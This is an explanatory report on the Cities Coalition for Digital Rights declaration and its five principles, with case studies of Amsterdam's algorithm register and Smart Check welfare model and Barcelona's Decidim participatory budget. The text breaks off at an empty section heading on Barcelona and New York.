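# The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights declaration and its five principles

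## What is the declaration, and who drafted it?

The declaration of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights is a one-page text in which city governments commit to five principles on internet access, privacy, algorithms, public participation and open standards. Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York City launched it on 14 November 2018 at the Smart City Expo World Congress in Barcelona, as the technology news site Computable reported. Other cities have since signed it, and the signatories make up the coalition.

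Digital rights are human rights as they apply when people use the internet and digital technology. The founding cities defined them in roughly this way in the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' launch press release, *New York City, Amsterdam, and Barcelona Launch Global Coalition To Protect Digital Rights*, and added that people must enjoy the same rights online as offline. So the term doesn't name a new set of rights. Privacy is the easiest example, and Barcelona City Council's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights* page opens with it, saying that thieves take email passwords by the thousand and social media companies sell personal details to other companies.

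A city's role in this is less obvious, because national parliaments write most privacy and telecoms law and the largest platforms operate worldwide. Roel Raterink, international adviser to the city of Amsterdam, addressed this two days before the launch at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy, in Paris. He argued that cities have to deal with the consequences of rights violations, and that they have tools for doing so, since they manage public space and can set conditions for the companies they buy from. (The live captions in the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018* (2018), credit this speech to Jim Puckett, who was on the programme, but the session report, Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 DC Internet Rights and Principles* (2018), names Raterink.) *People-Centered Smart Cities*, a study of 13 member cities by Calzada, Pérez-Batlle and Batlle-Montserrat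 (2021), gives a similar list of what the coalition's cities hope to do, and adds leading public opinion and serving as a testbed for new rules.

Of these tools, buying power has the best example. Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2019* describes how advocates for blind people in the United States pressed Amazon for years, without success, to make Kindle books work with screen readers. In 2015, New York's schools delayed the final vote on a $30 million ebook contract until Amazon reached an understanding with them. The Kindle now has a built-in screen reader for everyone.

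But city governments also install cameras and sensors, hold data on residents and run algorithms, so they can commit some of the abuses they object to. The founding cities partly admit this in the press release. They mention risks to rights in people's dealings with public administration, and Amsterdam promises a neutral audit of an algorithm that routes 250,000 complaints a year about things like street rubbish, to check that it doesn't favour privileged neighbourhoods.

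### The preamble and the five principles

In *Our Principles & Declaration*, the version on the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' website, the signatories begin with what has gone wrong online. They mention misinformation and the concentration of power, then list censorship; the monitoring, sharing and sale of personal information without consent; unaccountable decisions based on "black box" algorithms; harassment and hate speech on social media; and the undermining of democratic processes and public opinion. The press release has nearly the same passage, but without censorship, misinformation or the concentration of power. At least misinformation and the concentration of power were in the declaration from the beginning or very near it, since they appear in the extract in URENIO's *Cities coalition for digital rights* (2018), published five days after the launch.

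In one of the declaration's two main sentences, the cities call themselves "the closest democratic institutions to the people" and, on that basis, promise trustworthy and secure digital services. This is an assertion more than an argument. Being close to residents helps a city hear about a problem but gives it no legal authority over a social network.

In the other, the signatories give privacy, freedom of expression and democracy as examples of human rights principles that cities and companies must build into digital platforms "by design". "By design" means that whoever specifies a system settles these matters before anyone builds it. For instance, a city that collects only the data a service needs has less to leak. The sentence covers digital platforms in general, "starting with locally-controlled digital infrastructures and services", which a city can act on. Andrews (2018), in *Make digital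 rights as basic as human rights, say CTOs*, paraphrased the whole sentence the day after the launch, so it isn't a later addition.

The preamble closes with a promise to share practices and coordinate action, with the support of UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for towns and cities. Five "evolving" principles follow:

1. **Access:** everyone should have affordable internet and digital services on equal terms, and the skills to use them.
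2. **Privacy:** everyone should have privacy, security and control over data about them, and know who uses it and why.
3. **Algorithms:** everyone should have understandable information about the technical systems that affect their lives, and be able to question and change unfair ones.
4. **Participation:** everyone should have a voice on the internet and a collective part in shaping the city's technologies.
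5. **Open standards:** everyone should be able to use the technologies they choose, and cities should define their own digital infrastructure through open and ethical standards.

The wording of the fourth principle varies between copies. Helsinki's city records include a Cities Coalition for Digital Rights text with the same preamble but a different fourth principle.

### Who wrote it

There seems to be no public draft of the declaration, no minutes, and no recollection by anyone who worked on the wording. The record consists of three accounts, each by people with a reason to tell it their way, and some traces from the autumn of 2018.

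The founding cities present the declaration as growing out of their own work. In the press release they promise policies "in alignment with" the Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet, a 21-article document by the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition (IRPC), a group based at the Internet Governance Forum, and then describe their programmes at length. New York aimed for affordable high-speed internet for every resident by 2025 and had a privacy week in its public libraries; Amsterdam had a new digital policy that included a ban on Wi-Fi tracking; Barcelona had Decidim, its open-source platform for citizen participation, and a set of ethical digital standards. The press release is promotional, and the cities clearly fitted their programmes to the principles. They describe New York's 2016 guidelines, for example, as an effort to establish "open and ethical digital service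 standards", the exact title of principle five. But the programmes were real, and they show that the three cities had positions on most of these subjects before they wrote the declaration.

*'Human Rights are Digital Rights'*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, gives a different account of the declaration's origin. In this account, Marianne Franklin, a Goldsmiths professor and former co-chair of the IRPC, presented the Charter at the coalition's inauguration at the Mozilla Festival in London in November 2018, and the five principles stem from "her guidance and the Charter". The document is an impact case study, which a British university submits to a national research assessment to show that its research has had effects outside academia, so Goldsmiths had good reason to emphasize Franklin's influence on the cities as much as it could.

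Goldsmiths also got the date wrong. MozFest took place on 26–28 October 2018, and the launch followed 17 days later in another country. Peter Bihr, writing in the newsletter *S04E05* within days of the festival, places the cities coalition's meeting there and describes a group already working on the coalition, which Bihr had joined late. So Goldsmiths probably has the right event but the wrong month, and presents a working meeting as an inauguration. Nobody has said how far the principles had got by then. As proof, the study quotes a passage that it attributes to a press release but that comes from the declaration's own preamble. The passage credits the IRPC, which shows that the cities acknowledged a debt to it, but not that Franklin guided the wording.

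The Paris session provides better evidence of the Charter's influence. Raterink, a city official speaking before the launch and not for a research assessment, described the coalition as "really based on" the Charter. I would discount this only a little because Franklin was chairing and the IRPC was the host. Franklin's email to the IRPC's members, *IGF Paris 2018* (Franklin, 2018), announced on 30 October that the three cities would take part, so the two groups were in contact by then, about two weeks before the launch.

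Calzada and colleagues credit the United Nations, calling the declaration "a direct outcome" of UN-Habitat's advocacy for "people-centered smart cities", a programme meant to turn attention from technology to residents. Calzada lists UN-Habitat among three affiliations, and the two co-authors worked for Barcelona City Council, so all three were writing about something their own institutions were involved in. They may have been well informed as a result, but they cite no document from before the launch, and the UN-Habitat papers behind the claim date from 2021. UN-Habitat described a smaller role for itself. In its *Global campaign to advance digital rights targets 100 cities in 100 days* (2019), the three cities form the coalition "with the support of" the agency. In the launch press release, UN-Habitat's human rights officer is "eager to collaborate" with the coalition, which would be an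 odd way to describe something the agency had created.

None of the three accounts covers Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in much detail. According to Mozilla's *Internet Health Report New York City*, Mozilla fellow Meghan McDermott supported the New York team that started the coalition with officials from Amsterdam and Barcelona. Mozilla is praising its own fellowship here, but Bihr independently thanks McDermott for the invitation to join the group.

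It is likely that officials in the three cities' technology offices wrote the declaration, with McDermott's help and the IRPC's material to refer to, and that UN-Habitat lent its name and support. It is not known who chose the specific wording.

### From the Charter's 21 articles to five principles

In the preamble, the cities say they drew inspiration from the IRPC, "the work of 300 international stakeholders over the past ten years". The phrase describes the IRPC and its work, whose main product is the Charter, rather than the drafting of the declaration. The number is close to the size of the IRPC's mailing list, which has over 320 participants according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Internet Rights and Principles*. The same page lists the seven-member expert group responsible for the Charter's text, including the editor, Dixie Hawtin.

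The Internet Rights & Principles Coalition (IRPC) recounts the Charter's history in its booklet edition, *The Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet* (2019). After a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, one group set out to write a bill of rights for the internet and another to write principles for governing it. By 2008 they had agreed that the two projects should be combined, and in early 2009 they merged into the IRPC. Members wrote the text jointly, online and in meetings, and human rights experts checked it against international law. The IRPC released a first full draft in Vilnius in 2010 and opened the current version, 1.1, to wider comment a few months later. In 2011 it published a short version of ten principles for campaigning.

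The cities published no table showing which article went where, so the matching below rests on a comparison of the two texts.

| Principle | Charter articles on the same subject | What the cities added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | 1 (access), 2 (non-discrimination), 10 (education), 13 (disability) | Equal terms for digital services generally |
| 2. Privacy | 3 (security), 8 (privacy), 9 (data protection) | "Sovereignty" over one's data; physical as well as virtual places |
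| 3. Algorithms | 2 (non-discrimination), part of 5 (access to government information) | Algorithms and artificial intelligence |
| 4. Participation | 15 (public affairs), 19 (internet governance), part of 11 (diversity) | A collective say over the city's own technologies |
| 5. Open standards | Parts of 1 and 11 (choice of software, open standards) | Cities' control of their own infrastructure |

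Some of the borrowing is close. Principle five pairs "interoperability" with "inclusion", as does the IRPC's short version, which calls for open standards that allow "interoperability and inclusion of all for all". Principle two's control over personal information closely resembles Article 9. The additions seem to reflect the cities' own concerns. None of the Charter's 21 articles is about algorithms, which is unsurprising for a text from 2010, and the Charter is addressed first to states and then to companies, with no particular attention to municipal servers. Barcelona was already promoting a manifesto on technological sovereignty when the declaration appeared.

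The cities also softened the Charter's wording. The Charter uses "everyone has a right to" for human rights and "shall" or "must" for principles needed to support them. The declaration's principles nearly all use "should". The word "right" appears in them only once, in principle two, referring to the right to know what happens to one's data.

Much of the Charter has no principle of its own in the declaration: free expression, religion, assembly and association, children, work, consumer protection, health, development, and legal remedy. Cities' limited powers may explain some of these omissions, since courts and labour law are mostly national matters, but they don't explain the absence of children, given how many cities run schools. Brevity doesn't fully explain the omission of free expression either, because the IRPC kept it when it cut its own Charter to ten short principles. The loss of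 legal remedy may matter more in practice. Article 18 of the Charter includes a right to a remedy and to due process, while the declaration offers only the "ability to question and change" unfair systems and doesn't say where a resident would go to do it.

The preamble still covers free expression in two places. It lists censorship first among the abuses, and it includes freedom of expression as one of the three human rights principles that the cities want built into digital platforms. A resident who wanted to hold a signatory city to free expression would have to rely on the preamble.

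## What do the principles on access, privacy and algorithms promise?

The first three principles have the same wording on the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' website and in its 2019 booklet, which also lists actions a city can take under each. The cities define almost none of their terms, so what the principles mean depends a lot on what the cities have written and done since.

### Access

In principle one, the cities say everyone should have "affordable and accessible internet and digital services on equal terms", plus the skills to use them and "overcome the digital divide". Connection, affordability, accessibility and skills each need their own remedy, because a city can succeed at one and fail at another. A cable may run past a flat whose tenant can't pay the monthly bill. A blind resident with a cheap, fast line may find that the city's online forms don't work with a screen reader,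 and another resident may be able to use the forms but not know how to fill them in.

The cities set no connection speed, and no price or share of income that would count as affordable. "Accessible" could mean usable by disabled people or merely available. "On equal terms" leaves open whether a poor neighbourhood should pay the same as a rich one or less. UN-Habitat's *Addressing the digital divide* defines the divide to include devices as well as connectivity and skills. Principle one doesn't mention devices, though a connection is of little use to someone without a computer or phone.

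The actions in the booklet are modest: an "existing or planned" commitment to universal broadband, existing or planned literacy programmes, and public education campaigns. None deals with price, and a city could meet the first two just by having a plan. Accessible digital platforms appear only under principle four.

New York's goal of affordable high-speed internet for everyone by 2025 was much more exact. In the launch press release, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights cited free Wi-Fi at Queensbridge Houses, the country's largest public housing complex, as progress. In January 2020 Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration released an Internet Master Plan, under which the city would help build shared infrastructure for competing providers. Eric Adams, who became mayor in 2022, dropped that plan within the year and launched Big Apple Connect, in which the city pays established cable companies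 to give public housing tenants free internet. The programme covers only those tenants, so it falls well short of the goal. New York abandoned a mayor's promise when it changed course, but it did not clearly break principle one, which has no deadline.

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Positioning cities as champion of digital inclusion* (2024) fills some of the gaps. It calls for pilot programmes to supply devices and connections, online tools that visually impaired and neurodivergent people can use, local observatories to measure exclusion, and "digital helpers" who sit with residents while they deal with paperwork online. Boston already recycles and distributes used devices, Bordeaux Métropole has an observatory, and Utrecht requires companies that win city contracts to make a social contribution, such as devices or lessons. The coalition admits that cities, especially smaller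 ones, often can't find money to continue these projects after the pilot phase.

Principle one doesn't promise service to people who stay offline, but the coalition now recommends that cities reopen offices and send staff out to residents. Grenoble was already keeping physical counters for all its administrative procedures when it joined in 2019. A staffed counter probably helps a resident who can't or won't use the internet more than a training course does.

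### Privacy

In principle two, the cities want data protection in "both physical and virtual places" to give everyone privacy and a say over information about them. This should ensure confidentiality, security, dignity, anonymity and "sovereignty over their data", including the right to know what happens to the data, who uses it and why.

The cities list privacy, security, anonymity and data sovereignty together without ranking them, but a city can't always provide all four at once. Privacy limits who may see information about a person, security stops others from getting at it anyway, anonymity means that nobody can connect it to a name, and data sovereignty leaves the person in control of its use. Milan's Digital Citizen Folder, one of the booklet's examples, is an online store of residents' official documents. To keep strangers out, Milan makes people log in with Italy's national electronic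 identity or another strong check, so nobody can use the folder anonymously. Any service that pays benefits or issues permits has the same conflict between security and anonymity.

Amsterdam's workable answer is to apply anonymity mainly in public space. City of Amsterdam's *Agenda digitale stad* (2019) aims for people to be unobserved there, and City of Amsterdam's *Datastrategie gemeente Amsterdam 2021 2022* (2021) adds that they should be able to move around anonymously. This fits the phrase about "physical" places and still lets the city ask people for their names at service counters.

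The booklet lists actions a city can take, such as publishing a data protection policy, passing local privacy legislation, and developing tools that residents and visitors can use to protect themselves. But none of them helps an official decide what to do when security and anonymity conflict.

#### The pandemic principles of 2020

The coalition's most detailed reading of principle two came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were introducing apps that recorded who had been near whom. According to Barcelona City Council's *Global declaration to safeguard digital rights in the use of technology* (2020), Barcelona proposed ten principles and ten other cities contributed, including Amsterdam and New York. The coalition released them in June with the UN Human Rights Office and other partners, as Eurocities' *10 principles for the responsible use of technology for COVID-19 response* (2020)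 records. In Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *CC4DR Position Statement & Recommendations*, they are:

1. Nexus and proportionality: use the technology and its data only for what the crisis strictly requires.
2. Impermanence: stop when the risk becomes insignificant, delete all personal data, and write the end date into both the law and the software.
3. Consent and trust: keep use voluntary, without coercion or rewards.
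4. Privacy by design: protect users and their contacts, and judge privacy by the real risk that someone could re-identify them.
5. Control: treat citizens as the primary owners of the data they generate, "where possible".
6. Openness and transparency: use open code and formats, so that outsiders can audit them.
7. Responsiveness: build on what public health authorities know and need.
8. Participation: let citizens' feedback change the technology, and consider human rights when choosing suppliers.
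9. Social innovation: pay attention to behaviour and social cohesion, which matter as much as the software.
10. Fairness and inclusion: serve all communities equally, with particular attention to marginalized groups.

The first five turn the general language of principle two into instructions that a programmer or lawyer could follow. Impermanence is the most useful addition, because the declaration has no rule on when a city must stop collecting data or delete it. The ban on rewards is stricter than a request for consent. It would rule out, for instance, letting only app users into a building.

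In a more cautious statement, the coalition told authorities to choose measures of success beforehand and to withdraw a tool once its benefits no longer exceeded its costs or risks. It pointed out that error rates acceptable for a whole population could hide unacceptable ones for a minority. The coalition also demanded open code, but it acknowledged in the explanatory notes that publication isn't always feasible, and it let cities adjust all the principles to local needs. Officials from only five cities signed the statement, when the coalition had more than 50 members.

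#### Consent and children

In 2020 the coalition mostly wanted governments to collect little data and delete it soon, but by 2024 it was also promoting more data sharing, with permission. The coalition's *For a consent-based and transparent data management in cities* (2024) calls for prior human rights assessments, common transparency standards, data literacy programmes, open data, and wider use of services that let people choose which organisations may exchange data about them. Stavanger, in Norway, tried this in a project on urban planning and public health that let participants choose whether to share their heart rate or location. Helsinki led the preparatory work, which, according to the coalition's *The MyData Task Force report is out now!*, consisted of six workshops with 55 participants from 11 countries.

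The paper also describes a large limit on data sovereignty. Public authorities don't need consent to provide services that the law requires of them, because the law already permits the necessary data processing. A resident can't withdraw from the tax register, for example. So for a city's core work, "control" mostly means the right to know. Consent matters for additional services, most of which the coalition describes as still experimental.

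The declaration has no principle specifically about children, but in November 2025, ahead of a vote in the European Parliament, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights called for bans on addictive design and on advertising targeted at minors, and for stronger enforcement of existing EU law. It supported age checks that preserve privacy, but warned that children could easily get around them, that platforms might use them as an excuse to moderate less, and that broad restrictions could hold back young people's development. This is another conflict within principle two, because a site can't keep children out without checking adults as well. Spanou reports in *EU Parliament Declares the Internet “Strictly Unsafe” for Children* that the Parliament went further on 26 November, backing a minimum age of 16 for using social networks without parental consent in a non-binding resolution.

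### Algorithms

Under principle three, everyone should have "understandable and accurate information" about the technological, algorithmic and artificial intelligence systems that affect their lives, and "the ability to question and change unfair, biased or discriminatory systems". The heading also includes accountability, data and content, but the sentence below it has nothing specific about accountability or content. The cities don't define "unfair" or "biased", and they don't say who decides whether a system is unfair or biased, who must answer questions about it, or who would change it.

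The booklet's actions mostly concern information. Only one deals directly with algorithms, and it is to start a process for more transparency and accountability in algorithmic decisions. The others are to keep an open data portal, publish data on city services, and protect net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike.

#### What an algorithm register can do

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first municipal algorithm registers in 2020. A register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with their purpose, data and risks. Amsterdam's began with three entries, and the City of Amsterdam (2021) invited readers to send feedback. There is demand for this information. In a survey on openresearch.amsterdam, 57% of respondents said they cared whether the municipality used an algorithm to make a decision.

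A register helps with the part of principle three that promises information. Residents can learn from it that a system exists and roughly how it works, which they need to know to question it. But an entry describes the system in general, and someone whose application has gone wrong needs to know what the system did in their case. They also need evidence about results for different groups, which the city may not have collected, and an official with a duty to reply. To change the system, they need someone with power over it. A feedback form provides none of this unless the city attaches a procedure to it. The city also writes the entry itself, so an omission may go unnoticed.

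#### The street-report audit

At the launch, Amsterdam promised a neutral audit of its street-report algorithm. The city explains the method in Algorithm Register's *Reports public space*, an entry in the Dutch national register last changed in September 2025. The software breaks each report into words and gives more weight to distinctive ones such as "rubbish" than to "the". It then uses logistic regression, a common statistical technique, to estimate which category fits and so which department should get the report. If its certainty is below 40%, a person decides.

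The entry doesn't mention a bias audit, and the city left the "considerations" field blank. It describes delay as the main harm from a mistake and gives an accuracy score of 0.88 out of 1 across categories. That score is respectable, but it doesn't show whether reports from one neighbourhood are misrouted more often than those from another, which the audit was meant to check. Even a neutral router would not correct for residents of some areas reporting less in the first place. The question of bias mattered more by 2021, when the City of Amsterdam counted more than 400,000 reports, up from just over 250,000 in 2019.

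If anyone carried out the audit, the result doesn't seem to be public. KPMG's *City of Amsterdam* describes the consulting firm's work with the city on controlling algorithms but names no algorithm or finding. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2019), a record of Dutch parliamentary questions, the responsible state secretary said that Amsterdam hadn't informed him of its plans to check algorithms.

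Another entry gives a reason to be careful with registers in general. Waadhoeke, a rural municipality in Friesland, uses similar software, and its Algorithm Register entry, *Reports public space / Signals*, repeats much of Amsterdam's text, including the 300,000 past reports used for training and a link to Amsterdam's privacy page. Waadhoeke may well use a model trained on Amsterdam's reports, but a resident who follows the link to learn how their own municipality handles data will end up on Amsterdam's website.

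#### Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. The system gave each benefit application a risk score. Applications that scored above a threshold went to an investigator, who could request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and told its history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

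The city did much of what principle three seems to require. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

It also tested for bias, which meant deciding what bias was. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depends on that decision. These are its figures for the original model:

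| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible but political, and the word "biased" in principle three doesn't specify which measure to use.

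To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, with little or no improvement in finding applications that deserved a closer look. Part of the reason is probably that over half the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about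 7% of the beneficiary population. A higher threshold could have reduced the excess flags, but wouldn't obviously have removed the new bias.

Some caution is needed with these results. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals. They also couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier numbers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them. If it did, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier record.

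Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 and later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, but the two detailed accounts agree on 2023. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The City of Amsterdam (2023) had replied to the audit office only weeks before the pilot ended, acknowledging the risk of biased algorithms but arguing against a ban.

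Amsterdam did unusually well at informing people about Smart Check, listing it in the algorithm register in spring 2023 and giving reporters the code. It did less well at letting people question and change the system. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, got the city to drop age and other variables. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the method was disproportionate. The city went ahead. The City of Amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, which is accurate but incomplete. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. The people affected could therefore change details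 of the system, but it was an official who decided to stop it, after seeing bad results.

The pilot's harms fell on real applicants, though it could be defended as working the way a pilot should, since the city looked for harm, found it and stopped. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination really only becomes measurable once it has happened, which makes a small trial with close measurement look sensible. After the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Principle three is about technological systems, so it doesn't protect applicants from the caseworkers' bias.

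#### What EU law requires

For signatory cities in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already makes much of principle two binding. A city needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for using personal data, must tell people what it does with the data, and must assess high-risk processing before starting it. The GDPR doesn't give people a general right to anonymity. It does give them the right to human review of significant, fully automated decisions about them, and to contest the outcome. Smart Check passed cases to human investigators, so it is arguable whether that right would have applied. Algorithm registers can help outsiders check compliance. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) used the Dutch register to examine the country's ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam.

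The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess eligibility for public benefits. Lighthouse Reports notes that these systems will need an entry in an EU register. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027. They would very probably cover a system like Smart Check, but almost certainly not a program that sorts complaints about rubbish. Neither law lets residents change an algorithm directly, though they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

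This regime doesn't cover New York's agencies when they deal with the city's own residents. Since July 2023, a binding city rule has required bias audits from employers who use AI to screen staff, but it wouldn't cover a welfare system like Amsterdam's.

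## What do the principles on participation and open standards ask of a city?

The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights has published two versions of principle four, on separate pages of its website that are both titled *Our Principles & Declaration*. In both, the cities call for open and transparent ways for residents to engage with them. But the versions, which can be called the management version and the policy version, differ on what residents get to do.

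| | Management version | Policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Presence online | Everyone should "be represented on the internet" | Everyone should have "full representation on the internet" |
| What residents help to shape | The technologies designed for them | Local digital infrastructure and services, and city policy in general |
| The common good | Residents' part includes "managing our digital infrastructures and data as a common good" | City policy-making is "for the common good" |

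In the management version, the common good is a way of running a resource, while in the policy version it is the aim of a decision. Suppose a company wants the data from a city's bicycle counters. If residents manage that data in common, they help set the terms on which anyone may use it, and they can refuse. If they only have a say in policy, the city asks for their views and then decides.

The policy version may be weaker in some respects, but it covers all city policy, while the management version covers only technology. The management version is also less firm than it looks, because managing is one of the "opportunities" that a city should offer, and "our" infrastructure could mean the cities' as easily as their residents'. "Common good" has a looser sense too. In the coalition's 2019 booklet, Grenoble calls public data a common good, meaning that anyone can see and reuse it, which gives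 residents no control over what the city collects.

It is unclear which version came first. The booklet has the management version and dates from after 4 February 2019, since it mentions Grenoble's vote to join on that day. The City of Helsinki's *Liittyminen Cities for Digital Rights -verkostoon* (2019) records that Helsinki's mayor committed the city to an attached declaration a week after that vote. The undated copy on Helsinki's document server is very probably that attachment, and it has the policy version. If it is the attachment, the policy version existed within three months of the launch and can't be assumed to be a later revision.

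Both versions stayed in use. UN-Habitat (2020) printed the policy version in January 2020, and the same year Toronto's council received a copy of the declaration from the coalition's home page that used the management version. The coalition doesn't seem to have explained the difference. It used the policy version in its 2024 recommendations, so that version is probably current, but residents could fairly hold a city to whichever version it endorsed.

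The cities don't explain what being "represented on the internet" means. It could mean that people find their own language, neighbourhood and community online. This reading is closer to the booklet, which recommends that cities document the demographics of local internet users and commit to making progress. It could also mean that people have a say in decisions about the internet and the data on it. Pierri and Calderón Lüning (2023) argue for something close to this, a collective approach to digital rights that covers justice, representation and participation as well as access. On this view, residents who can withhold their own data would still lack representation if they had no say in why the city collects everyone's. The second reading fits the principle's heading, "Participatory Democracy, diversity and inclusion", better, but the first would be much easier for a city to measure.

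The booklet's other actions under principle four are to develop digital participation tools, use existing platforms to involve residents in government, and make platforms accessible. A city could do all of this without letting anyone else manage its data. The booklet's example, Milan's Digital Citizen Folder, is weaker still because it involves no participation.

### Decidim

Barcelona's Decidim is a better test. Residents use the platform to propose, discuss and vote on projects, and anyone can reuse, improve and audit its code. The city launched it in February 2016 and by 2019 had more than 32,000 registered participants, according to Barcelona City Council.

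The participatory budget that Barcelona began in 2020 shows how a proposal moves through the platform. The city set aside €30 million for residents' projects. Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026), the project's own account, describes these steps:

1. Residents aged 14 and over submitted 1,982 proposals, each with a location and an estimated cost, and commented on one another's.
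2. City staff checked whether each proposal was legally, technically and financially feasible, and published their reasons. They approved 823.
3. Residents each supported between two and ten of the approved proposals, which reduced the list to 204.
4. The proposals' authors and city technicians worked out the details and costs in workshops.
5. Residents voted in their own district and one other, choosing projects until the district's money ran out. They selected 76.
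6. The city posts progress on each project, and follow-up committees of officials and proposers monitor the work.

About 4% of the proposals won funding. Staff review removed 1,159 proposals and residents' choices removed 747, so officials cut more of the list than voters did. Officials had to justify each rejection in public, which constrained them, but the word "feasible" leaves room for judgement.

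A total of 64,571 people took part, 52,601 of them online. That is about 4% of Barcelona's population, which was 1,732,066 at the start of 2025, according to Barcelona City Council's *Estat de la Ciutat i Acció de Govern* (2025). The share of eligible residents was a little higher, because younger children couldn't take part. People could vote only on the platform, so the city opened staffed points for those who needed help. For the final vote, it also let residents take part without an account, after checking them against the municipal register. Decidim doesn't break the total down by income or neighbourhood, so it is hard to tell how representative the voters were.

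The results bind the city only partly. Barcelona's own rules require it to hold participatory processes when it adopts its action and investment plans, as Barcelona City Council's *Primers pressupostos participatius de Barcelona* explains. That duty doesn't oblige the city to follow the results, but in practice it mostly has, and a later evaluation by the council put completion of the first round at over 80%. One exception was a project in the Raval district, which the city dropped because it clashed with the extension of the MACBA, a contemporary art museum. The city moved the money to children's play areas nearby, according to Barcelona City Council's *Pressupostos participatius 2020-2023*.

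For the second round, in 2024–25, the city again offered €30 million and planned a mayor's decree to give the chosen projects legal certainty. Barcelona City Council's *Comissió de seguiment*, a presentation on how the city would follow up the projects, described the decree as still awaiting approval.

Barcelona comes close to the policy version but not to the management version, because residents used the budget for things like greener streets and a cricket ground, not to run the city's data or digital systems. The Decidim software comes closer, since its users and developers have a forum, Metadecidim, where anyone can propose changes to it. Even so, the city's own IT institute keeps "effective control" over publicly funded development of critical projects under Barcelona City Council's *Policy on technological sovereignty and guidelines for its implementation*.

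At the coalition's workshops in 2024, officials described "participation washing", in which a city consults residents for appearances and gives them no influence. The coalition's *Reinforcing citizen participation in shaping urban digital ecosystems* (2024) makes five recommendations: make participation accessible to everyone, increase transparency, train officials, update the rules on participation and procurement, and test new technology in "sandboxes" before using it in public services. Its detailed advice is to combine online tools with meetings and paper surveys, involve residents in designing the process, tell them what happened to their suggestions, and let them keep commenting as an AI system changes.

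The coalition also says that residents should have real decision-making power, but its main recommendation is better public debate, including through the Socratic method. This would help the many residents who find technical subjects hard to follow, but it wouldn't do much about their lack of power. Amsterdam's Participation Council understood Smart Check well enough to oppose it, and the city went ahead anyway.

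### Two claims in one principle

Under principle five, residents should be free to choose which technologies they use and should get equal "interoperability, inclusion and opportunity" from digital services. Under the same principle, cities should define their own technological infrastructure, services and agenda through "open and ethical digital service standards and data".

Interoperability means that products from different makers work together. Open standards make this possible because any maker can read the specification and build to it. Open-source software, which Barcelona usually calls free software, has a licence that lets anyone read, change and share the code. It can still store data in a format that no other program reads, while a closed program can follow an open standard. Without either open standards or open-source software, a city risks supplier lock-in, where changing supplier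 costs so much that it has to stay.

Open standards serve both claims. If a city publishes its forms in an open format, residents can fill them in with any program, and the city can replace the software that produces them. But the claims can conflict. A city that defines its own infrastructure might choose a single login app, and a resident whose phone can't run it loses their choice of technology. The cities don't say which claim should take priority.

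"Standards" is also ambiguous, because it can mean technical specifications or rules for how a city should work. Barcelona City Council's *Ethical Digital Standards BCN* is a list of guides of the second kind, which set rules for officials and suppliers on subjects such as procurement, free software and data. Principle five could cover both kinds, so a city that adopted an ethical code but kept buying closed systems could claim to follow it.

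#### Barcelona and New York

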